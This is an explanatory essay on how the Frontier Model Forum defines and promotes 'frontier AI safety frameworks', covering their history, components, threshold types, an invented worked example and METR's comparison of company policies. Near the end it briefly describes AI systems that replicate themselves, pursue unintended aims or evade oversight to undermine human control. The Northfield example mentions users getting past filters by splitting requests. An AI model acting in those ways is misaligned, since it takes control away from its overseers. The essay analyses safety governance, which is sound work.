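# How the Frontier Model Forum uses the term "frontier AI safety frameworks"

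## The Forum and the documents it set out to name

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that six large AI developers fund and oversee. In 2024 it began using the term "frontier AI safety framework" for a kind of document that its members and their competitors publish under many titles. Each document describes how a company will identify, assess and limit the most severe risks from its most capable models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The Forum applies the term to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment.

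The choice of a common name matters mainly because lawmakers now attach duties to documents of this kind. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework". In June 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, released a discussion draft that goes further. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), it would require top developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

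Under a rule like that, a company has to know which of its documents count, and titles are a poor guide. The research non-profit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps an index of these documents called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR included Nvidia's "risk assessment" among the published policies. It left out Samsung, although Samsung had published a document titled "on-device AI Safety Framework". It also left out IBM, because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices.

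### The organisation and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint announcement, which Google posted as *Frontier Model Forum*, gave it four objectives: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and others, and supporting AI applications to problems such as climate change and cancer detection. The Forum's description of its work no longer includes the last of these. In *Our mission*, the Forum lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to make it easier for companies, governments and researchers to share information. It concentrates on large risks to public safety, above all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks, and safety frameworks cover much the same few risks.

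The founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models", which, taken literally, no existing model could do. For membership, the Forum now considers a model to be at the frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on common benchmarks or on tests for high-risk capabilities. The Forum deliberately made this definition broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could take part.

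Such a body also suited a promise that AI companies were making to the US government that year. In the September 2023 text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards on frontier AI safety.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. The Forum said at the time that both had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into development. By 2025 the published criteria were more specific. The Forum's *Membership* requires each member to publicly disclose its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of frontier models, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a deployment, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. The first two requirements come close to describing a safety framework.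 Agreement among members that such documents are worth having is therefore partly a condition of entry, which makes it weaker evidence than it might seem of what developers outside the Forum think.

Many developers are outside the Forum. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, Meserole (2026) named the same six member firms as two years earlier: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, Mistral AI, Cohere and China's Zhipu AI were not on the list.

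Chris Meserole has been the Forum's executive director since October 2023. He came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he directed its AI and emerging technology initiative. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023) reported that the Forum would set up an advisory board within months, as the founders had also announced. The Forum now mentions only an operating board of member representatives when it describes its governance.

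The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists that board's members and their job titles. They are Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, a director of AI policy and governance at Meta, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and a director at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Most of them deal with governments or run internal governance, which is relevant when the Forum writes of consensus among its member firms, although it also draws on the firms' technical staff through expert groups and workshops.

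The Forum is a small organisation funded by its member firms' fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool of research grants that its founding members set up with several philanthropies.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations, and has a policy against lobbying. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures. The Forum does publish definitions and best-practice guidance, and it contributes to standards work. Meserole's testimony cited one such effort, a draft from the US standards committee INCITS on managing the risks of frontier AI. Legislators and standards writers need vocabulary, and a body that supplies it can influence what they write without lobbying them.

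### What a safety framework does

The core of a safety framework is an if-then rule that a developer writes before needing it. For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, then specified safeguards must be in place before release.

The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer fixes in advance. The developer has to test its models both during training and at the end, and judge from the results whether a model has reached the threshold. The "then" half is a set of mitigations. For the biological example, these might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft, since a thief could run the model without the other safeguards. If the model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer does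 not deploy it. Some frameworks extend this rule to training. Anthropic described the 2024 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

Much of a safety framework's value depends on when the company writes it. A company that first asks how much risk is too much when it has a finished model and a launch date has an obvious reason to find the risk tolerable. If it published a rule a year earlier, employees, journalists and regulators can hold it to that rule. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum's first brief on the subject, likewise emphasizes specifying thresholds, evaluations and mitigations before developers build the models concerned.

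The weakness of these frameworks is that the same company writes the threshold, runs and interprets the tests, and can revise the document. METR, which supported the idea, predicted in an early primer, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe compared with business as usual. But it expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks.

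These frameworks are also narrow by design. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) limited its commitments to catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A framework of this kind does not cover biased outputs or copyright disputes, even if the company takes them seriously elsewhere. A safety framework is a standing procedure for models that may not exist yet, so it also differs from a system card, which a developer publishes to report its testing of one model.

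### Names in use before the Forum's

Anthropic, one of the Forum's founders, published the first document of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It described the policy as a set of technical and organisational protocols for managing the risks of increasingly capable systems. A week later, METR published a primer that used "responsible scaling policy" as a general term for any document that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up models until those protections improve. "Scaling" here means building more capable models, largely by training with more computing power.

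METR had been advising several parties on such policies before its primer came out. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company documents that it has updated several times, METR says it introduced the concept in 2023. In an April 2025 post, the Frontier Model Forum traced the idea to METR and Anthropic, both in September 2023.

"Responsible scaling policy" could easily have become the general name for these documents. AISafety.info's introductory article *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* still uses it that way, and treats other companies' documents as their own versions of an RSP "with various names". In the autumn of 2023, ahead of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government favoured a close variant, "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic welcomed the government's advocacy of the practice in its submission for the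 summit, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and said that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

The UK government used a looser label in its announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The six companies were Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. These companies make up the Forum today, although Amazon and Meta had not yet joined at the time.

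Other developers did not use Anthropic's title. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Their reasons can only be guessed at. They may not have wanted to borrow a competitor's wording, and "scaling" describes what a developer does to its models better than it describes a plan for managing risk. Anthropic had already used the word "framework" in the opening paragraph of its own policy, where it committed itself to "a concrete framework for managing these risks". Google DeepMind's title contained every word of the Forum's later term except "AI".

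### The Seoul commitments

"Safety framework" became the common term through an agreement that the United Kingdom and South Korea brokered. On 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit, the two governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included all six members of the Forum, together with companies from Canada, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. According to AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to show how they were meeting the commitments by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France was to host in February 2025.

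The companies made eight commitments. They agreed to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds and what they would do if a model met or exceeded one. If no mitigation would suffice, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining commitments cover continued investment in the ability to do this, internal accountability, public transparency and the involvement of outsiders.

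The commitments were voluntary and gave the companies considerable discretion. They could define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment context, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them. They could also withhold commercially sensitive information if its sensitivity was disproportionate to the benefit of publishing it. More organisations signed later, and the British government added them to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025.

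Several companies already used the phrase in the UK government's press release on the day of the announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Brad Smith of Microsoft wrote about what "safety frameworks" must help to do, Reid Hoffman of Inflection AI looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France, and the head of technology at the Emirati company G42 committed the company to "rigorous safety frameworks". OpenAI's Anna Makanju offered the Preparedness Framework as an example of the practices that the commitments would spread. Meserole, for the Forum, welcomed the commitments and said the Forum looked forward to helping turn them into practice, but he did not use the phrase.

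### The Forum takes up the subject

According to the dates in Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, the Forum's briefs up to the end of July 2024 covered red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), measuring training compute, security practices and safety evaluations. In a progress update of 29 August 2024, the Forum announced that it had "begun work on safety frameworks" and would publish shared understandings of their common elements. METR released the first version of its comparison of company policies on the same day.

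The update also slightly changed the wording of the Seoul commitments. The signatories had promised "a safety framework focused on severe risks", but the Forum wrote that the commitments required them to publish "a Frontier AI Safety Framework". The capitals turned a description into the title of a type of document, and "frontier AI" replaced the words about severe risks. The substance of the promise was the same, and the Seoul text had itself applied only to frontier AI, but the Forum went on to use the new name as a heading for documents with different titles.

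The Forum aimed to develop these documents as well as catalogue them. Its *Safety Frameworks Workstream* page lists its aims as to "develop and refine the concept of safety frameworks", establish best practices and give guidance on putting them into effect. In its 2025 annual report, the Forum claimed "a key role in pioneering" the documents. The claim is fair for some of its members, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the earliest ones. It is harder to accept for the Forum itself, which took up the subject almost a year after Anthropic's policy and three months after governments and companies had settled on the phrase in Seoul.

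The Forum published the first brief on 8 November 2024. Its examples of frontier AI safety frameworks were documents from three of the Forum's six members (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and one from Magic, a start-up outside the Forum.

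## What the Forum says a safety framework should contain

The Frontier Model Forum listed five components of a safety framework in its November 2024 brief. It drew them from the Seoul commitments, its members' published frameworks and expert advice, and called the list a preliminary consensus among member firms. The brief's footnotes link each component to one or more of the eight Seoul commitments, so the list is both a template for frameworks and an interpretation of the commitments. The Forum acknowledged that other approaches might also satisfy the commitments.

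| Component | What the developer writes down | What it triggers | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which severe risks the framework covers and how the company studies them | Thresholds for each of those risks | I |
| Capability and risk thresholds | The levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards or becomes unacceptable without them, with reasons | Extra safeguards once a model reaches the level | II |
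| Capability and risk assessment | How, when and how often the company tests its models | A finding on whether a model has reached a threshold | I, II |
| Risk mitigation | The safeguards planned for each threshold | Release or further training if the safeguards work, restriction if they do not | III, IV, V |
| Risk governance | Who checks compliance, how the company revises the document and what part outsiders play | Oversight and revision of the framework | VI, VII, VIII |

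### How firmly the Forum words each component

The Forum said that, in their frameworks, companies "should identify and analyze" the risks that their models pose through CBRN weapons development and cyberattacks, and should explain how they assess those risks accurately. One way is threat modeling, in which analysts work out step by step how someone could use a model to cause harm. In 2024 the Forum saw no broad agreement on adding other subjects, such as increasingly autonomous systems.

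The Forum was nearly as firm on thresholds. A framework should define them clearly and give the reasons for choosing them, but a company need only disclose "as appropriate" how outside experts or its home government contributed. Commitment II of the Seoul text, in AGORA's copy, also calls for specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. The Forum's brief does not ask for such examples, which is a pity, because they let a reader check what an abstract threshold means.

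The Frontier Model Forum wrote that a company should describe how it will decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and when and how often it will test. For example, it might test again whenever the relevant capabilities have increased twofold, fourfold or sixfold, although the brief does not explain how to measure a doubling of capability. The Forum used much softer wording on publishing results, writing that companies "should also consider committing to" sharing information about their assessments, as appropriate. In Seoul, the companies had promised to be publicly transparent, with limited exceptions.

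The central promise of a safety framework is in its mitigation component. If a model passes a threshold and they lack effective safeguards, companies "commit to taking appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until they have them. The Forum added that all existing frameworks contained this commitment. The words "such as" allow for some other action, and "public" allows a company to keep using the model internally, where someone could still steal it. The brief's summary table puts it more directly, listing "a commitment to pause" development or public deployment if risks remain too high after mitigation. Both versions are weaker than the outright ban in Commitment IV.

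Risk governance has the weakest wording of the five. Each of the Forum's six recommendations on it carries a qualifier:

- Frameworks "may" list the measures that ensure internal compliance, to the extent feasible and if other documents do not cover them.
- They should specify oversight mechanisms "as appropriate".
- They should set out a process for updates "as appropriate".
- They may detail the approvals that changes require, "if appropriate".
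- Companies should "consider" noting when they will make material revisions public.
- The framework should indicate how outsiders helped to develop it, "if applicable".

The Seoul signatories had promised without such qualifiers to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and to explain changes of approach in public updates.

Some of the brief's other qualifiers are justified. The Forum wanted companies to describe their mitigations only in as much detail as they could without weakening them, since a detailed account of a filter helps people get around it. But naming the executive who can stop a launch doesn't help an attacker. A company may well keep such details in another document. Still, a framework could omit much of this component and fit the brief, even though the component provides most of the protection against a company bending its own rules under commercial pressure.

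### Four types of threshold

The November brief left the choice of threshold largely open. The Forum's later brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (7 February 2025), compared four types of threshold.

A compute threshold is a set amount of computing power used in training. Developers can measure training compute easily, and so far models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But better algorithms may let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power than expected. A compute threshold can therefore miss a small dangerous model, and it can also leave evaluators with many large harmless models to test. The Forum would use it at most as a first filter.

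A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, which is what people ultimately care about. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little data on past failures and little understanding of how their systems fail. The Forum also thought that choosing an acceptable level of risk would involve difficult trade-offs between values, and that people outside the companies should take part in the discussion.

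A capability threshold specifies an ability, such as giving clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for such an ability before release, and it is more directly related to the harm than an amount of computation is. Testing reveals less about who will use the model after release and in what circumstances, which also affect the danger.

To set an outcome-based threshold, a developer identifies an outcome it regards as intolerable and describes scenarios in which someone uses a model to bring it about. The developer then tests whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The Forum's example was the approach Meta had published four days earlier. The advantage of such a threshold is that its scenarios can stay relevant as the technology changes. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) adds the drawback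 that comprehensive and realistic scenarios are hard to define and evaluate.

The Frontier Model Forum called capability thresholds "an effective compromise between risk and compute thresholds", because they relate more directly to harm than compute does and are easier to measure than risk. This seems right given what companies can test today, but companies still have to estimate risk when they set a capability threshold. A company that sets its threshold at helping novices, rather than at helping experts, has already roughly judged which is more dangerous, and it can do so without publishing an estimate.

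The Forum has since kept to this view. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that capability thresholds were also the most common type for cyberattacks. It suggests using compute to pick out the models worth examining, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether its general capabilities have changed materially.

### Two thresholds in sequence

In June 2025 the Forum refined both the choice of risks and the use of thresholds. Its report, Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), gives four features that make a risk especially suitable for a framework:

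- **Heightened marginal risk.** The model adds to the danger, and is more than an equally effective alternative to existing tools such as search engines.
- **Severity and scale.** The harm would affect many people or cause economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility.** There is a believable path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could be immediate, or impossible to undo.

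Because of the last feature, a company may have no time to react once the harm begins, so it should set its threshold in advance. The Forum now saw consensus emerging on three subjects: CBRN threats, cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as systems that rapidly improve themselves. Seven months earlier, it had found no broad consensus on autonomous behaviour.

The report also describes two thresholds that a company applies in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without additional safeguards. A model that crosses it may still be released, but it receives closer assessment and stronger protection. The company then applies an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to decide whether the model, with its safeguards in place, is safe enough to release or train further.

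This separation is useful because the same ability can justify different decisions, which a single capability threshold cannot reflect. For example, a company may be able to offer a model safely through a service it monitors, but not as weights that anyone can download and modify.

The acceptable deployment threshold, however, requires the kind of risk estimate that capability thresholds were supposed to avoid. To apply it, a company has to judge how much risk remains, given its test results, the expected effectiveness of its safeguards and the resilience of society. The Forum also calls thresholds of this type "residual risk thresholds". Four months earlier, it had called risk thresholds challenging to implement because reliable estimates were hard to produce. The Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published on 30 June, reported that some developers and outside researchers had begun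 to explore structured ways of estimating residual risk.

### An invented example

Northfield, a fictional company, is about to train a model that it expects to be good at biology. The figures that follow are invented.

Northfield begins with risk identification. It asks biosecurity specialists how a small group with basic scientific training might try to make a known biological weapon. The specialists divide the attempt into stages, from acquiring materials to release, and conclude that most such groups would fail at the practical laboratory work. A model that coached a group through that work would remove the main obstacle. The risk has all four of the Forum's features, so Northfield includes it in the framework.

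The next component is the enabling capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' biological thresholds were mostly variations on one question: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Members described the amount of help with words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which the Forum acknowledged left developers to exercise judgement. Northfield sets a numerical threshold, which its model crosses if it at least doubles novices' success rate at laboratory tasks, compared with the online resources of 2023.

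Northfield can assess its model with the three methods in Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A relative assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already evaluated, a bottleneck assessment tests the model for a skill that experts think is an obstacle for attackers, and a threat simulation has people attempt a large part of the threat scenario with and without the model. Northfield tests a version of its model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker may find a way past refusals.

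- **Relative assessment.** The new model beats its predecessor clearly on biology benchmarks, so the comparison cannot show that it is safe.
- **Bottleneck assessment.** It answers laboratory troubleshooting questions about as well as specialists do.
- **Threat simulation.** Volunteers attempt harmless stand-ins for the laboratory steps. With the 2023 resources 10% succeed, and with the model 30% do.

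The model has crossed the enabling capability threshold. Northfield based this conclusion on several evaluations rather than one, as the Forum advises, but it may need to go further. The Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents and specialised biological software may have capabilities together that are not apparent when developers test them separately.

Northfield now has to choose its mitigations. The Frontier Model Forum sorts mitigations into five groups: limiting what the model knows, training it to behave safely, detecting and blocking misuse, controlling access, and helping others, such as governments, defend against harm. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists biological safeguards and their weaknesses. For example, further training can undo a model's refusals, and users may get past a filter by splitting a harmful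 request into innocent-looking steps. Northfield trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a program that screens questions and answers.

Under Northfield's acceptable deployment threshold, no more than 12% of novices may succeed with the safeguards on, even if expert testers help them evade the safeguards. In the first trial 22% succeed, mainly by breaking up their questions. Northfield therefore holds the model back, as its commitment to restrict deployment requires. It adds monitoring that connects a user's questions over several weeks, and in a second trial 11% succeed. Northfield releases the model as an online service but does not publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could train away the refusals and avoid the monitoring.

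Northfield might also ask a biosecurity laboratory to repeat the second trial. In its August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum said outside assessors can confirm a developer's own work, test its safety claims by independent methods, and supply expertise or capacity the developer lacks. It said these assessments complement internal processes but do not replace them, so Northfield would still make the release decision.

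For risk governance, Northfield names an executive who can block a release, has its board review her decisions, and promises to publish any change to the 12% limit and explain why it was made. These rules would matter most if the second trial had come out at 13% and the company had already announced a launch date. Under the November 2024 brief's wording, Northfield could have left much of this out of its framework.

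### Fixed baselines and marginal risk

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report treated as an open question whether to measure a model's added danger against a fixed past baseline or against what is currently available. Northfield used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline. Suppose a rival now releases an equally capable model without safeguards. Northfield's model would then add almost no danger beyond what anyone could already obtain, and the company could argue for relaxing its safeguards, even though the model would be as dangerous as before when compared with the 2023 resources.

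A fixed baseline gives companies a consistent standard, but it could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. The alternative is to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already possible. This measure adjusts as circumstances change, but it allows what the Forum called "risk creep," in which several models may each add too little risk to exceed any company's threshold but together add a great deal.

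Suppose that novices start with a 10% success rate, and that every company accepts an increase of up to two percentage points over the best tools available at the time of each release. Five successive releases can then bring the rate to 20% without any company breaking its rule. If the companies instead measured the two points from a fixed baseline of 10%, the second release, at 14%, would already exceed the limit.

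The Forum's members had not agreed on a baseline for comparing their models. In the biological thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI with the tools of 2021, while Amazon used other publicly available research or tools, with no fixed year. According to the Forum, Anthropic could also reconsider its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. OpenAI could adjust its own if a competitor had released a similar system without comparable protections, but only after confirming that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Both companies committed to remaining more protective than the competitor.

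The Forum suggested that developers could commit to safety standards as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would discourage companies from undercutting one another, but it would not prevent risk creep, because the baseline can move. A fixed standard would prevent risk creep, but the Forum doubted that developers could sustain one without industry-wide or international standards.

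## The claim of a shared industry practice

The Frontier Model Forum drew up its list of components when, according to its *Issue Brief* of November 2024, only a handful of firms had published a safety framework and the concept was still "relatively nascent". The Forum claimed only a preliminary consensus among its members on how to structure one. Two members, Meta and Microsoft, did not publish a framework until February 2025, so the consensus was partly a plan for documents that some of the firms had yet to write.

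### From a handful of frameworks to twelve

The Frontier Model Forum held a side event called "Securing the Future of AI: Harmonizing Frameworks and Approaches" at the French summit of February 2025, which was the deadline for the Seoul signatories' frameworks. Ten panellists discussed the frameworks' core components and open questions about their design. The event also covered steps towards aligning standards globally.

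The Forum made a larger claim two months later, on 22 April 2025, when it announced a series of technical reports on putting the frameworks into practice. It wrote that twelve major developers had published frameworks, "demonstrating a growing industry consensus on responsible development practices".

The twelve published documents are weaker evidence of consensus than they seem. All twelve developers had promised to publish one by signing the Seoul commitments, and a company can keep that promise without agreeing with the others about what the document should require. By December 2025, METR counted twenty signatories, including four that had joined after the summit, but only twelve published policies. All six Forum members had published one, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. METR listed Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Inflection AI among the companies that had not yet published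 one.

The Forum's count of firms with published frameworks also rose. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that "more than a dozen" leading firms had published them, but six months later METR counted twelve. The two may have used different criteria for what to include.

The Forum supported its claim of a shared practice with a list of twelve documents, so the criteria for inclusion matter. In a footnote to the April announcement, the Forum calls them "published frameworks" but doesn't say what qualified them. Only one, G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework, has the Forum's term as its title. Seven of the titles contain "frontier" and four contain "safety". Magic and Anthropic both called their documents policies. The Forum also called Magic's document a policy in November 2024, but listed it in the April footnote as the "AGI Readiness Framework".

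Grouping documents by function is reasonable when companies choose their titles freely. But the twelve documents don't all do much the same job, though a reader who finds Nvidia's risk assessment next to Anthropic's policy will assume that those two do. METR observed that Nvidia's and Cohere's documents emphasise risks in particular domains rather than focusing solely on catastrophic ones. The risks it found in Cohere's were malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Cohere's document counted towards the twelve even though the Forum had said that a safety framework should identify risks from CBRN weapons, and METR listed none in it.

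The first technical report, published on the same day as the announcement, covered testing models for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum described it as "a field-wide perspective", but explained that the developers' practices it referred to were mainly those of the Forum's members. All six frameworks given as examples also came from members. The Forum was more careful in later reports. It said that the June report examined how its members develop their frameworks, and that the August report on third-party assessments described approaches "used or considered" by members, which could include approaches not yet in practice.

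### The case for harmonisation

The Frontier Model Forum's claim of consensus is about the high-level structure of the frameworks, on which it saw growing agreement. It still called for harmonisation because it saw "significant variation in how they are implemented" and wanted to reduce it.

In the Forum's view, harmonisation would set clear expectations about what counts as adequate safety and security, and let people compare different companies' assurances about their models. It would also turn general principles into consistent practices that people can evaluate and improve, which the Forum considered the most important benefit.

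Microsoft and Google define their thresholds differently, which makes their models hard to compare. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a model reaches the "high" level for CBRN weapons if it meaningfully helps someone with a science or engineering education develop and deliver a known threat. Google's threshold, as METR quotes it, concerns help to actors with low to medium resources that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". If each company reported that its newest model was just below its threshold, outsiders could not tell which model was more dangerous.

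The Forum makes a weaker case for where the common level should be. Companies can harmonise on a lax practice as easily as on a strict one, and a body that identifies best practice mainly by surveying its members is likely to choose something close to what they already do. That would still help if the members' practice is better than other developers', which it may well be, but it would do little to show whether the practice is good enough.

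In June 2025 the Forum acknowledged that companies still differed in how they assessed the likelihood of harm and in how they mitigated it. In August it cautioned that its report on third-party assessments did not set standards, which "do not exist at this time". Member firms often differed in why and how they used outside assessors. The assessors also designed their studies differently, and without technical standards their results were hard to compare. So two years after the first framework, it was still difficult to make the comparisons that harmonisation was supposed to allow, even among the Forum's own members.

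### Counting the common elements

METR's comparison of company policies partly tests the consensus. In the December 2025 version, METR checked the twelve documents for nine elements and named the companies whose policies contained each one, so readers can count the Forum's members separately.

| Element | All twelve | Six Forum members | Six other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 6 | 3 |
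| Security for model weights | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Accountability | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Process for updates | 12 | 6 | 6 |

"Full capability elicitation" means testing a model in ways that bring out everything it can do, so the results do not understate the danger. All six members said they would do this, but G42 was the only other developer to say so.

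The members' documents contain 53 of a possible 54 elements, and the missing one is conditions for halting development, which Amazon's lacks. The other six documents contain 36 of 54 and vary widely. G42's has all nine elements, one more than Amazon's, while Cohere's has four and lacks conditions for halting either development or deployment. The Forum stated in November 2024 that every existing framework promised action such as restricting both development and deployment. Whether or not that was accurate at the time, it is not true of the twelve documents on the April list.

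These figures support the Forum's original claim of a consensus among members much better than its later claim about the industry. Developers outside the Forum agree on including safeguards, some form of oversight and a way to revise the document. But half or fewer include each of the elements that make a framework an if-then rule: thresholds, thorough tests and conditions for stopping.

Even the members' near-perfect score should be discounted somewhat. METR drew up its elements in August 2024 from what the early policies of three Forum members, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had in common, so those policies were bound to do well. The other three members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, are a fairer test. Together they have 26 of a possible 27 elements, so the agreement is real, but it may not be independent. At least Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks after the Forum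 had circulated its list of components, and members had been discussing the subject in its working groups. Such influence would be a success for a body that wants to spread a practice, but it would also mean that the six similar documents are not six separate judgements that the approach is right.

The count also doesn't measure how strict a commitment is. METR counted xAI as having capability thresholds because of a document that outlines thresholds and procedures xAI "may utilize". It also counted Magic, which gives "illustrative" capability levels in its policy and promises to develop the detailed evaluations later. METR defined accountability as an intention to set up internal and external oversight, which helps explain why it counted all twelve companies as having it.

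The count also leaves out conditions attached to a commitment. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google warned in its early 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches the "critical" threshold, the higher of its two. Both companies get the same mark for halting development as a company that promised to stop earlier and regardless of what its competitors did.

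METR compared what companies had written, and this comparison cannot show whether a company ran the tests it promised or delayed a launch when its own rule required it. METR also cautions that indexing the documents does not mean endorsing their substance.

### Autonomous behaviour

The Forum changed its position on autonomous AI between November 2024 and June 2025, which shows that a consensus can form within a few months and can be loose.

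When METR compared the first policies in August 2024, it already found thresholds for automated AI research and for autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running. The Forum's caution that November may have reflected the views of members that had not yet published frameworks. Most of those members covered the subject when they did publish.

The Frontier Model Forum wrote that its members' frameworks each included "two or more" of the three domains. This wording allowed for Meta's framework, which dealt only with cybersecurity and with chemical and biological threats, according to METR's list of the risks each policy covered. The other five members covered autonomy in some form, as did Magic, Naver and xAI, for a total of eight of the twelve developers.

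The phrase "some form" covers very different dangers. The Forum's category includes systems that act against human intentions and systems that improve themselves so quickly that governance cannot keep up. A company could worry about the second danger even if it were certain its models would always obey. METR found that Anthropic and Amazon covered automated AI research, while Naver and xAI covered loss of control. Google DeepMind covered both automated research and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. These companies agree that autonomy belongs in a safety framework, but they need different tests for it, and a model could pass one company's tests and fail another's.

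### Revisions in 2026

Several members revised their frameworks in 2026, and the risks they cover became more similar. In April, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which updated the company's Frontier AI Framework and filled a gap by adding a section on loss of control. Meta applied the new framework to its model Muse Spark and concluded that the model lacked the autonomous capability needed to pose loss-of-control risks. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* lists loss of control among the catastrophic risks that the company assesses, along with chemical and biological risks and cybersecurity.

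Microsoft had added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its framework in February. For CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, Microsoft defines four levels of risk and says what each requires before deployment. It has not yet defined levels for the two new risks, and says only that it is researching how to evaluate models for them and what criteria to set.

Google went further in April, when its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combined misalignment, which the company had previously treated as exploratory, with automated AI research. The framework also sets a threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this threshold when it can understand its circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. From then on, Google periodically assesses the risk, including from using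 the model inside the company.

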